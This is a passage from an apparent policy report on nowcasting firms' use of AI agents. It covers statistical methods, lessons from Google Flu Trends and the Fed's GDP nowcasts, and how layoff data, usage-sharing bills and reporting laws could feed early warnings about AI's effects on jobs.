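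## Nowcasting the present level of agent use

An index that combines tokens, payments and survey answers can show that agent use is spreading, but its value has no direct meaning. A nowcast is an estimate in the same units as its target, such as "27% of firms use agents this month".

A nowcast covers the time between the latest official figure and today, so even a perfect one won't show a stall in adoption until the stall begins. *Nowcasting* (Giannone, Reichlin and Small, 2007) presents an influential model for estimating current US GDP growth. Beyond the current quarter, neither the model nor professional forecasters predicted growth more accurately than simply assuming it was constant.

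A nowcast is more useful the later the official figure comes out. The Census Bureau publishes BTOS results within three weeks, so a nowcast of general AI use would save little time. The British government's yearly survey, one of the few that cover agents, takes about six months to come out. If the next wave follows the same timetable, the latest figure will be almost a year and a half old when it is replaced.

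### Linking a slow survey to fast data

The analyst chooses a reliable but slow target, such as a survey of randomly chosen firms, and some faster series that are imperfectly related to it, such as payments to AI companies. A model fitted to past periods, for which both are available, estimates the target from the faster series. The analyst reruns the model whenever new data come out. When the survey results for a period are published, they replace the nowcast and show how large its error was.

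The simplest model is a bridge equation, which relates a quarterly target to the quarterly average of a monthly indicator:

$$y_q = \alpha + \beta\,\bar{x}_q + \varepsilon_q$$

If the quarter's last month is missing, the analyst usually forecasts it from the indicator's own past. Averaging gives every month the same weight, although recent months may matter more. A mixed-data sampling (MIDAS) regression estimates the weights instead:

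$$y_q = \alpha + \beta \sum_{k=0}^{K} w_k(\theta)\,x_{m-k} + \varepsilon_q$$

Here $m$ is the latest month or week, and $\theta$ is one or two numbers that set the shape of a smooth curve of weights, so twelve weekly readings don't need twelve separate coefficients. According to *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026), web searches and news text have improved nowcasts that already used standard economic data.

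Even a bridge equation needs more history than most AI surveys have. The OECD (2026) publishes annual figures for the share of firms using AI, which was 8.7% in 2023, 14.2% in 2024 and 20.2% in 2025. These figures give only two yearly changes, and an equation with two coefficients will fit two changes perfectly with almost any indicator.

The analyst also has to decide how to convert one measure into another. Around the end of 2025, Ramp found that 46.6% of businesses in its sample paid for AI, while the BTOS estimate of use was about 18%. By September 2026, Ramp's figure was 55.9%. To estimate the BTOS figure from it, an analyst could have assumed that any one of three relationships between the two figures had stayed the same.

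| Assumed to stay constant | Estimate for September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Difference between the two rates (28.6 points) | 27.3% |
| Ratio of the two rates (2.6) | 21.6% |
| Ratio of the odds (4.0) | 24.2% |
| Actual BTOS figure | About 24% |

The odds are the number of users divided by the number of non-users. The ratio of the two groups' odds stays constant if adoption in both follows logistic curves with the same speed and a ceiling of 100%, which is some reason to prefer this method. But it has only succeeded once, and it is easy to pick the best of three methods after seeing the answer.

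### A dynamic factor model

Giannone and colleagues wanted to use about 200 monthly series, far too many to give each its own coefficient in an equation for GDP. They assumed that a few unobserved factors cause most of the movement that the series have in common. If $x_{i,t}$ is series $i$ in month $t$, the model is

$$x_{i,t} = \mu_i + \lambda_i' F_t + \xi_{i,t}$$

$$F_t = A F_{t-1} + B u_t$$

$$\hat{y}_q = \alpha + \beta' \hat{F}_q$$

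In the first equation, $F_t$ contains the factors, $\lambda_i$ measures how strongly series $i$ responds to them, and $\xi_{i,t}$ is movement specific to that series. The second equation describes how the factors change from month to month, and $u_t$ contains the new shocks. The third converts the factors into a nowcast of the target. Giannone and colleagues used two factors, but a model of agent use might start with one, representing general growth.

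The series end on different dates, a pattern Giannone and colleagues call a "jagged edge". In mid-November 2026, for example, an analyst would have had nearly complete data on job advertisements up to the start of the month, Ramp's index for October, BTOS results about a month old, and a British survey from the spring.

When a figure is missing, the model sets the variance of $\xi_{i,t}$ to infinity. A series gets less weight the more variable its own noise is, so a missing figure gets none. The other series and the second equation then determine the estimate for that month. The Conference Board instead forecasts a missing component from that component's past values alone.

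Estimation takes two steps. The analyst first cuts off every series at the last date they all share and extracts principal components, the weighted combinations that capture most of the common movement. Regressions on these components give the model's coefficients. The analyst then runs all the data, including the jagged edge, through a Kalman smoother, which weights each observation by its precision.

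Giannone and colleagues tested the model on the years 1995–2004. In the first month of a quarter, it was less accurate than assuming constant growth, but it became more accurate in the second month, after the employment report came out. The Philadelphia Fed's business survey reduced the error considerably because it came out early. Industrial production measures output more directly, but other series had already supplied the same information by the time it appeared. The test copied the usual timing of releases but used data collected in March 2005, so it did not include the effect of revisions.

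Borri and colleagues have already built something like the first part of such a model for AI. The broad AI measure in their study of job advertisements is the first principal component of weekly growth in OpenRouter's tokens, spending and daily users. They used it to study share prices and did not link it to a survey of firms. To serve as a nowcast, it would also need data from other sources, because if OpenRouter wins customers from a competitor, all three series rise together and the increase would look like growth in AI use.

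### One update

Suppose that the last survey implies that 25% of firms use agents, with a standard error of 2 points. New payment data, once converted into the survey's units, imply 29%, with a standard error of 4 points. If the two errors are independent, the best weight for the payment data depends on the squares of the standard errors:

$$k = \frac{2^2}{2^2 + 4^2} = 0.2$$

The estimate moves a fifth of the way from 25% to 29%:

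$$25 + 0.2 \times (29 - 25) = 25.8$$

The new standard error is $\sqrt{(1-0.2)\times 2^2}$, or about 1.8 points. The payment data have changed the estimate by less than a point and made it slightly more precise.

This calculation treats the survey as a measurement of the present. If the analyst thinks adoption may have risen or fallen since the survey, with a standard deviation of 3 points, the survey's variance rises from 4 to 13. The weight on payments becomes 0.45, the estimate 26.8% and the standard error 2.7 points. The nowcast therefore depends more on the fast data as the survey ages.

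Suppose the payment sample overstates adoption by 5 points because its firms are unusually keen on software. Without this bias, the payment estimate would have been 24% and the nowcast 24.8%, so the bias makes the nowcast 1 point too high. The standard error is still 1.8 because its formula contains only the variances.

An error of one point is tolerable, but it grows if the analyst adds more payment data before the next survey. The table below assumes that adoption doesn't change and that each month's random error is independent.

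| Months of payment data added | Total weight on payments | Standard error (points) | Error caused by the bias (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 50% | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| 12 | 75% | 1.0 | 3.75 |

After a year, the nowcast appears almost twice as precise as after the first month, but it is nearly 4 points too high.

An analyst who suspects a bias of about 5 points but doesn't know its direction can include it in the payment data's variance. With $n$ months of data, the variance of the average is $25 + 16/n$. The random part, $16/n$, shrinks as data accumulate, but the 25 remains, so the payment data never get more than 14% of the weight.

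Comparing payments with each new survey would help measure the bias, but the bias can change between surveys. The U.S. Census Bureau found that AI use rose between December 2025 and May 2026 among firms with at least 20 employees, but did not change significantly among smaller ones. A payment sample of mostly larger firms would have exaggerated overall growth. Ramp also notes that its data miss employees who use personal accounts for work. If their employers start paying for the same tools, measured adoption will rise even if nobody uses AI more.

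### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends used web searches to estimate how many visits to US doctors were for flu-like illness. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention published the official figures after a delay of about two weeks, so a nowcast would have been useful.

Google's engineers had screened 50 million search terms for those that best matched just 1,152 data points. They had to remove terms about high-school basketball, which is popular in winter but unrelated to flu. The first version missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which began outside the usual season. Google updated the model, but its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013. In early 2013, it estimated more than twice as many visits as the CDC did.

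Over the test period, Google's search-based estimates had an average error 56% larger than a simple projection from old CDC figures and the time of year. Combining the searches with the CDC figures gave an error 25% smaller than the projection alone. The searches therefore contained useful information, but Google would have needed to combine them with the official data.

*Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* attributes the errors at least partly to changes in Google's search engine and to the decision not to use earlier CDC reports in the model. Google had begun suggesting related searches and possible diagnoses, which probably led people to search for flu more often. AI companies also change their products often. If an update makes a coding agent call more tools for each job, a model estimated before the update will overstate agent use.

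Anyone who publishes a nowcast of agent use therefore needs to show that it is more accurate than a projection from past surveys alone. It also helps to check whether errors persist. Google's errors in one week predicted its errors in the next, so its engineers could have corrected many of them.

### The New York Fed's suspension

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York began publishing a weekly nowcast of GDP growth in April 2016, using a dynamic factor model. It stopped in September 2021 because the pandemic had caused unprecedented swings in many of the model's inputs (Almuzara, Baker and colleagues, *The New York Fed Staff Nowcast 2.0*, 2023).

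Such swings can distort a model for years, because standard estimation methods square each deviation. If a series usually changes by 1% a month, a single change of 20% counts as much as 400 ordinary months, so the model's coefficients may mostly reflect the pandemic.

The New York Fed relaunched its nowcast on 8 September 2023 (New York Fed, 2023). The new model detects outliers and allows the economy's long-run growth rate to change, according to Fulcrum (2023), an asset manager whose researchers had developed some of the model's features.

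Outliers are harder to handle in data on agents, because a sudden jump may be the start of the growth the analyst is trying to measure. Discarding every extreme month of OpenRouter data would have removed the lasting surge in agentic tokens in December 2025 as well as the brief one in May. It is better to run the model with and without the extreme month and publish both results until later data show which was closer.

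### Gold imports and GDPNow

The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta faced a similar choice in early 2025. Its model, GDPNow, estimates current US GDP growth by adding up forecasts of GDP's components. The model's estimate of annualized growth for the first quarter of 2025 fell from 2.3% to −1.5% within a week (Pendered 2025, *GDPNow*).

Imports had jumped in January, and the model subtracts imports when it calculates GDP. Much of the increase was gold, which owners were moving into US vaults before any new tariffs could apply. Gold imports rose from $13.2 billion in December to $32.6 billion in January, and this rise accounted for 60% of the growth in the goods trade deficit. Official GDP figures adjust for such gold because moving it between vaults has little to do with US production.

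The problem was hard to see in the data available at the time because the early trade report included gold bars in a broad category of industrial supplies, and the detailed figures came out only on 6 March (Higgins 2025, *The Switch*). From that day until the end of April, the bank published one nowcast with gold and one without. The gold-adjusted version then became the standard.

| Estimate of growth in the first quarter of 2025 | Annual rate |
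|---|---|
| GDPNow, a week before 28 February | 2.3% |
| GDPNow, 28 February | −1.5% |
| New York Fed, mid-April | About 2.6% |
| GDPNow, final estimate including gold | −2.7% |
| GDPNow, final estimate without gold | −1.5% |
| First official figure | −0.3% |

The New York Fed's figure, taken from Economist Writing Every Day's *GDPNow* (2025), was almost 3 points too high in mid-April, so two respected nowcasts were wrong in opposite directions.

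Gold accounted for only half of GDPNow's final error of 2.4 points. Higgins (2025), in *Challenges in Forecasting GDP Growth Last Quarter and This Quarter*, found that inventories had the largest error of any component. The model forecast that they would add 0.3 points to growth, but the first official estimate put their contribution at 2.25 points. Government statisticians had adjusted the March inventory figures to reflect the surge in imports, and the model could not predict such a judgement. An official estimate of agent use could contain similar adjustments, for example for firms that don't respond to the survey.

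GDPNow's final estimates missed by 0.51 points on average before the pandemic and by 0.65 points from 2021 to early 2025. The second average uses the gold-adjusted estimate for the first quarter of 2025, and would be about 0.72 with the model that was standard at the time.

Customers moving to OpenRouter from other suppliers could distort a nowcast of agents much as the gold imports distorted GDPNow. Whenever an input changes by a large amount, analysts need to find out which component caused the change and whether the target would count that component. They can do this only if AI companies publish enough detail, such as separate figures for new and existing customers.

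### Existing estimates for AI

Microsoft researchers have come closest to a nowcast of AI adoption. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used data from Microsoft's products to estimate the share of working-age people in each of 147 economies who actively use AI. *Measuring AI Diffusion Across U.S. Geographies* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extended this to US counties. The data cover several companies' AI services, including ChatGPT and Claude, but mostly record use on desktop and laptop computers.

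Many counties have too few Microsoft users for a reliable estimate from their own data alone, so the model combines each county's data with information on neighbouring counties, the rest of the state, age and how urban the county is. As in the worked update, more precise sources get more weight. New York County's estimate relies mainly on its own data, while the estimate for Harding County, New Mexico (population 635), comes almost entirely from the other sources.

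To test the model, the researchers left out one state at a time and predicted AI use in its counties. Across 1,602 large counties, these predictions differed from the full model's estimates by an average of 2.0 percentage points. No independent county figures exist to check them against. If Microsoft's customers everywhere used AI more than other people, both sets of estimates would be too high and the test would not detect it. The test also cannot show whether Microsoft's national estimate is right, because the model adjusts the county figures so that their average matches it.

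That estimate was about 31% of working-age Americans. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that 62% of people surveyed in the United States said they used generative AI in May 2026. Both figures could be accurate, because a person who tried a chatbot once may count in a survey but not as an active user. Neither figure measures use by firms or use of agents.

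Firms' expectations of their AI use have been checked against official data, but they are forecasts rather than nowcasts. TechInformed describes a US Bureau of Economic Analysis study that compared expected AI use in BTOS with actual use six months later. In the third quarter of 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than 25%, but it grew by 14%. Predictions made in late 2025 were much closer.

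Federal Reserve economists have estimated AI's effect on unemployment. Ahn and Carollo (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, divided workers by how exposed their occupations are to AI and how often their industries advertise for AI skills. For each group, they separated long-term trends in losing and finding jobs from the ups and downs of the business cycle. If a share $s$ of employed people lose their jobs each month and a share $f$ of unemployed people find one, unemployment settles at

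$$u^* = \frac{s}{s+f}$$

Ahn and Carollo estimate that language models had raised the long-run unemployment rate by about 0.2 percentage points by mid-2026, mainly because exposed workers found jobs more slowly. They stress that the estimate is very uncertain. In a hypothetical economy with a job-loss rate of 1%, a fall in the job-finding rate from 25% to 23.7% would raise the level at which unemployment settles from 3.8% to 4.0%.

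Atkinson, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, calculated that the fall in employment among young workers in the most exposed jobs could have raised total unemployment by at most 0.1 percentage points since November 2022. That figure assumes that each lost job added one unemployed person. It covers only young workers, so it doesn't contradict Ahn and Carollo's estimate. Neither estimate can be checked the way a GDP nowcast can, because no statistical office will publish how much unemployment AI caused.

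### The missing survey of agents

No central bank, statistical office or research group appears to have validated a nowcast of agent use. One could be built from existing data, but there is no survey to check it against. Equitable Growth's *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (2026) makes the broader complaint that the United States lacks detailed, real-time and impartial data on how AI affects workers and firms.

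A suitable survey would take a random sample of all firms, including those that don't use AI. Every quarter, it would ask whether software had done multi-step work in the previous two weeks without a person approving each step, and roughly how many employees give work to such software. If the wording changed, both versions would need to be used in the same quarter so that the results could be compared.

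The Census Bureau could do this cheaply by adding the questions to one BTOS survey every 12 weeks. With about 20,000 responses and adoption at 25%, the standard error would be about 0.3 percentage points before accounting for the survey weights. The same firms would answer each time until the sample changed each year, which would make changes in adoption easier to measure. The low response rate is a bigger concern. The Bureau could telephone a small random sample of firms that hadn't replied to find out whether they used agents more or less than firms that had.

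Validation would still take time. Giannone and colleagues could test their model on 40 quarters, while a quarterly survey that began in early 2027 would produce only eight results by the end of 2028. Eight results are enough to show that a nowcast is badly overconfident, provided forecasters publish each estimate before the survey result. If the nowcast's 95% intervals were accurate and its errors independent, three or more of the eight results would fall outside the intervals less than 1% of the time.

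## Turning indicators into warnings that someone can act on

A warning helps only if it reaches someone who still has time to respond, and how much time they need depends on the decision. The times in this table are rough estimates.

| Decision | Warning needed | Signals that could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| A government extends unemployment benefits | Almost none, if the law already contains the rule | Benefit claims, the unemployment rate |
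| A government runs an emergency survey | One to three months | Usage records, payments |
| A government retrains workers | A year or more | Job advertisements, hiring of young workers |
| A laboratory pauses the release of a new agent | Days or weeks | Capability tests, the laboratory's own logs |
| A laboratory notifies the authorities | None, because it reports what has already happened | The laboratory's own logs |

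Unemployment insurance can work without a forecast. Under a Senate bill described in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026), benefits could last 52 weeks once the unemployment rate reached 8.5%, compared with up to 26 weeks now. Nobody would have to show that AI had caused the unemployment. But the extension would take effect only in a severe downturn. Ahn and Carollo estimate that language models have raised the long-run unemployment rate by about 0.2 percentage points, so AI could badly hurt some groups of workers without triggering the extension.

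Retraining takes much longer. The Office of Senator Mark Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) collects endorsements of a bill that would make the AI industry pay for job training and a stronger safety net. If a college needs six months to set up a course and the course lasts a year, officials need 18 months' warning. No indicator has reliably given that much. Job advertisements for people to integrate AI appeared about two quarters before junior employment began to fall, and even that timing was doubtful.

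Shortening the preparation may be more practical, for instance by running small courses that colleges can expand quickly. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* similarly recommends policies that governments can adjust and scale as AI's effects appear. The warning also has to identify occupations, because a college can't use a national index to decide whether to retrain bookkeepers or translators.

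An emergency survey could start within weeks if statisticians had already tested the questions, but starting from nothing takes longer. The AWARE Act, for example, would give the Bureau of Labor Statistics up to 18 months after enactment to start collecting data on how AI affects hiring, employment and wages, according to the CHRO Association's *Newly Introduced Bill Would Expand Data Collection on AI Job Impacts*. A House committee approved the bill by 19 votes to 14 in June 2026.

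An AI laboratory can release an agent in stages, first to a few customers and then more widely, and monitor its logs at each stage. It needs little warning because it decides when the next stage begins. Bloomberg Government's *Hochul Signs AI Curbs Bill Opposed by Tech Industry* (2025) reports that a New York law will require AI developers to alert regulators to threatening incidents within 72 hours, starting in January 2027. That law concerns cyberattacks and other destructive events rather than jobs. A similar rule for work could require developers to notify regulators when, for example, the agentic share of tokens used by legal staff at a fixed group of customers doubles within a quarter.

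### When a warning justifies a response

Officials can make two mistakes. GovAI points out that overreacting to fears of job losses could waste resources, while preparing too little could leave workers without support. Let $C$ be the cost of a needless response. Let $L$ be the avoidable loss, meaning the harm that a response would have prevented, minus what the response would have cost. If the event has probability $p$, acting carries an expected cost of $(1-p)C$ and waiting carries an expected cost of $pL$. Acting is better when

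$$pL > (1-p)C, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > \frac{C}{C+L}$$

If $L$ is nine times $C$, officials should act whenever the probability exceeds 10%.

When events follow 5% of periods, the earlier indicator with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20% gives warnings that are right only 17% of the time, but this is still above the 10% threshold. The next table shows the average results when $L = 9C$ over 40 quarters, two of which come before sharp job losses.

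| Policy | Needless responses | Events missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never respond | 0 | 2 | 18$C$ |
| Respond every quarter | 38 | 0 | 38$C$ |
| Respond to each warning | 7.6 | 0.4 | 11.2$C$ |

The indicator is useful only if $L$ is between 4.75 and 76 times $C$. Below that range, even a warning doesn't justify a response. Above it, officials should respond every quarter, even without a warning, because the 1.3% chance of an event in a quarter without one is high enough to justify a response.

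The same warning can therefore justify one decision and not another. A survey costs little compared with the mistakes it could prevent, so a 17% chance may be enough to justify one. For retraining, $L$ might be only three times $C$, because some of the workers would have found new jobs anyway, and the threshold is then 25%. If a second indicator with the same hit and false-alarm rates also gives a warning, and the two indicators' errors are independent, the probability rises to 46%. A government could run the survey after one warning and pay for retraining only after both.

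Nobody knows these numbers precisely for agents. False alarms also do harm that is easy to leave out of $C$, since officials who have responded to several may ignore the next warning. The formula is still useful because it shows what people disagree about. Two officials may agree that the chance of job losses is 17% but make opposite decisions because one thinks $L$ is three times $C$ and the other thinks it is ten times $C$.

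### Who holds the data

An AI lab can see within hours that its customers are using more agents, but it can't see their use of rival products or whether they then hire fewer people. Governments have much fuller records of jobs and pay, but many of these records arrive late. Equitable Growth describes the main US sources.

| Records | Timing | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment insurance claims | Weekly | Many unemployed people don't claim or don't qualify |
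| Linked records of workers and employers | After 4–6 months | No occupations |
| Tax records | After 1–2 years | Too late for a warning, though they include contractors |
| Notices of mass layoffs | Before the layoffs | Employers send them to state and local governments, not the federal government |

The most useful missing piece is a link between firms' BTOS answers and the records of whom they employ. The Census Bureau already has both but has not connected them, Equitable Growth reports. Denmark's central bank used such a link to find that small firms that adopted AI hired less. At a Senate hearing covered in Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026), the economist Liya Palagashvili asked for business surveys to be linked to hiring and wages. She also wanted employers to add occupations to the wage records they file. Some states already collect job titles.

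California's tracker of AI-related job loss is perhaps the closest thing to an official early-warning series. People who claim unemployment benefits there choose their last occupation from a menu. *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) matches those occupations to AI exposure scores. The Office of the Governor of California (2026) announced the tracker on 25 June with data up to the end of May, a publication lag of about four weeks.

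Highly exposed occupations accounted for 30.3% of claims in 2023–25, compared with 27.8% in 2017–19. Hyman and colleagues consider the share broadly stable and found no statewide surge after ChatGPT's release. Claims from exposed occupations did rise among graduates, in the San Francisco Bay Area and in technology industries, and were still high in May 2026. The tracker covers so many groups that claims would rise in some by chance, but an effect of AI is plausible in these groups. The end of the technology industry's pandemic hiring boom could also have caused the rise, though this explanation is less convincing for claims in 2026.

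The tracker can detect layoffs if they are large enough. Unemployment claims from exposed workers jumped after major layoff announcements that were plausibly linked to AI. But claimants must have lost a job and have previous earnings, so the tracker misses graduates who can't find a first job. A hiring freeze like Klarna's would barely register, even though weaker hiring of young workers is the effect with the most evidence.

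### Plans to share usage records

The federal government has been slower. GovAI's *Understanding AI's Labor Market Impacts* explains that the White House's AI Action Plan directed the Department of Labor to set up an AI Workforce Research Hub. In August 2026, Equitable Growth still described the hub as a plan. Congress also told the Bureau of Labor Statistics to track job loss, creation and displacement due to AI. Nine senators wrote to the agencies in spring 2026 to follow up, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts* (2026).

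Public research hubs fill some of the gap. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab publishes the Canaries Dashboard and a separate monitor of AI adoption. Britain has a yearly government survey that covers agents.

The U.S. Senate's *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), a bill introduced in April, could make AI companies' records part of the official data. Companies could volunteer totals showing what kinds of task people use their systems for, by region, age group and date. The Department of Labor would put the combined data in a public database. The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Workforce Transparency Act* (2026) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the bill's supporters.

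The bill would help researchers more than anyone who needs a quick warning. A company's first submission would include two years of history, which would help researchers test whether an indicator gives early warning. But all data would have to be at least 91 days old. Agentic tokens on OpenRouter tripled between March and June 2026, so an official looking at March's figure in June would have seen a third of the current volume. The bill also wouldn't require companies to separate agents from chatbots, and it bans data about specific employers, so nobody could link the records to payrolls.

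Pooled data could also mislead when a new supplier joins the scheme. If its users were mainly programmers, coding's share of reported use would rise even if nobody had changed how they worked. Outsiders could not correct for this because the Department could not publish each supplier's figures. It could instead publish a second total for suppliers that had taken part throughout, provided there were enough of them to hide each one's figures.

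### Layoffs attributed to AI

The most widely quoted warning about AI and jobs comes from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which counts the job cuts that US employers announce and records the reasons they give. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports the firm's figures for AI, and *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) gives the totals.

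| January to November | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All announced cuts | 1,170,821 | 692,510 |
| Cuts attributed to AI | 54,694 | 142,393 |
| AI's share | 4.7% | 20.6% |

Job cuts attributed to AI rose by 160% while all other job cuts fell by about half. These figures don't show whether employers are replacing more people with AI or citing AI for cuts that they would previously have blamed on something else.

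The monthly numbers are also erratic. CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026) reports Challenger's count of 20,992 AI-related cuts in November, more than 16 times October's. That puts October at about 1,300 at most, compared with an average of about 12,900 a month for the year. A few companies may explain most of the jump. The firm's Andy Challenger told Giella that consumer products makers and insurers were now citing AI. Consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts in November, and Procter & Gamble said that month it would reduce its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030.

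Announcements like Procter & Gamble's make the national total a poor measure of current job losses, because the jobs may take years to disappear. But that delay leaves time for retraining. A credible plan that names a workforce and a date gives local colleges much more warning than any index does.

By contrast, no official mass layoff notice in New York has cited AI, according to Giella, even though the state has required businesses since 2025 to disclose whether the layoffs they report are related to it. New York employers announced 5,334 job cuts in November 2026 alone. If AI accounted for the same share of these as it did nationally over the year, about 1,100 would be due to AI. Some of those would not require a notice, but it is hard to believe that AI played no part in any of the reported layoffs.

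Employers' incentives probably explain some of the difference. Investors may be happier to hear that AI is making a company efficient than that its sales are weak. Citing AI on a government form offers no such benefit and could cause trouble with unions or legislators. The employment lawyer Michael Goldfarb told Giella that "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" without clear guidance on what counts.

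### What the reporting laws would count

Several states and members of Congress want employers to report more.

| Law or bill | Requirement | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Connecticut's Public Act 26-15 | Layoff notices cover links to AI | In force since October |
| California's SB 951 | Notice when AI causes mass layoffs, and quarterly state totals | Takes effect in July 2027 |
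| New York's AI Labor Information Act | Yearly reports on AI's effects on staff | Passed; no signature reported |
| Federal AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Reports of AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor | Before Congress |
| Federal AI Workforce PREPARE Act | Disclosure of AI's role in mass layoffs, and a research hub | Before Congress |

The New York bill would cover all publicly traded businesses and any others with more than 50 employees (Thompson Coburn, *New York Legislature Passes AI Workforce Impact Disclosure Bill*). The governor has until the end of the year to decide on it. The first reports would be due on 1 March 2027 (National Law Review, 2026). The federal Clarity Act would produce quarterly data on hiring and retraining as well as layoffs (Broadband Breakfast, *Senators Introduce Bill Requiring Transparency on AI Job Losses*, 2025).

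GovAI questions whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI, and the count also depends heavily on how the reporting question is worded. The PREPARE Act would require a report when AI "was a substantial factor" in a mass layoff, according to Nextgov's *AI's impact on US workforce receives renewed legislative scrutiny* (2025). The New York bill calls for an estimate of how many employees AI displaced. Suppose a company lays off 100 people, 30 because agents now do their work and 70 because sales have fallen. If it had to report whether AI was a substantial factor, it could record 100 AI-related layoffs. If it had to report the main cause, it would record none, and if it had to estimate the number displaced, it should record 30. If the company had stopped hiring instead, as Klarna did, it would record zero under all three wordings.

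A stricter definition of an AI-related layoff could help. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports that Challenger and Lightcast want employers who cite AI to name the work it changes. A statistical office could then count a layoff as AI-related only if the employer listed the tasks and the system that now performs them. Employers would find it harder to use AI as an excuse, but the count would leave out jobs cut because a company expects AI to do the work later.

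### Rules that are hard to game

An indicator often becomes less reliable once money or blame depends on it. If workers received extra benefits when AI caused their layoff, employers would have a reason to cite AI more often. If employers had to pay a levy for such layoffs, they would have a reason to cite falling sales instead. In both cases, the reported number of AI layoffs could change sharply even if the use of agents did not.

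Usage records have the same weakness. A supplier that wanted to look successful could raise its number of interactions by splitting each job into more requests. The Workforce Transparency Act would let the Secretary of Labor seek a court order against deliberate misrepresentation, but that might not cover this tactic because the requests would be real.

Governments can also put pressure on statisticians. In August 2025, President Trump fired the commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics after several disappointing jobs reports, according to HR Brew's *Economists call for more DOL data on AI's impact* (2025). The article also covers a letter in which 40 economists asked for better federal data on AI and jobs. Such data would be valuable, but a warning system is safer if it doesn't depend on one publisher.

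A state training agency could reduce all of these risks with a rule like the following, in which the thresholds are only illustrative. It would release money for an occupation when at least two of three things happened over six months:

- Hiring of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 10% relative to occupations with little exposure to AI.
- Unemployment claims from the occupation rose by 15% relative to the same occupations.
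- Job advertisements for it fell by 20% relative to the same occupations.

The data would come from a payroll company, the state's own records and job sites, so no single employer or AI supplier could trigger the rule. Because nobody would have to state whether AI was the cause, some of the money would go to workers who had lost out for other reasons, but they may need retraining just as much. Comparing each occupation with less exposed ones would keep an ordinary recession from triggering the rule everywhere at once.

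The agency would need to publish the definitions before the rule took effect, use the old and new definitions side by side for a time whenever it changed one, and save each month's figures as first published. Reviewers could then count the rule's false alarms as well as its successes.

Officials will sometimes have good reason to override such a rule, for example when a storm closes offices and claims jump. If they have to publish the reason at the time, reviewers can later compare their judgement with the rule's record.
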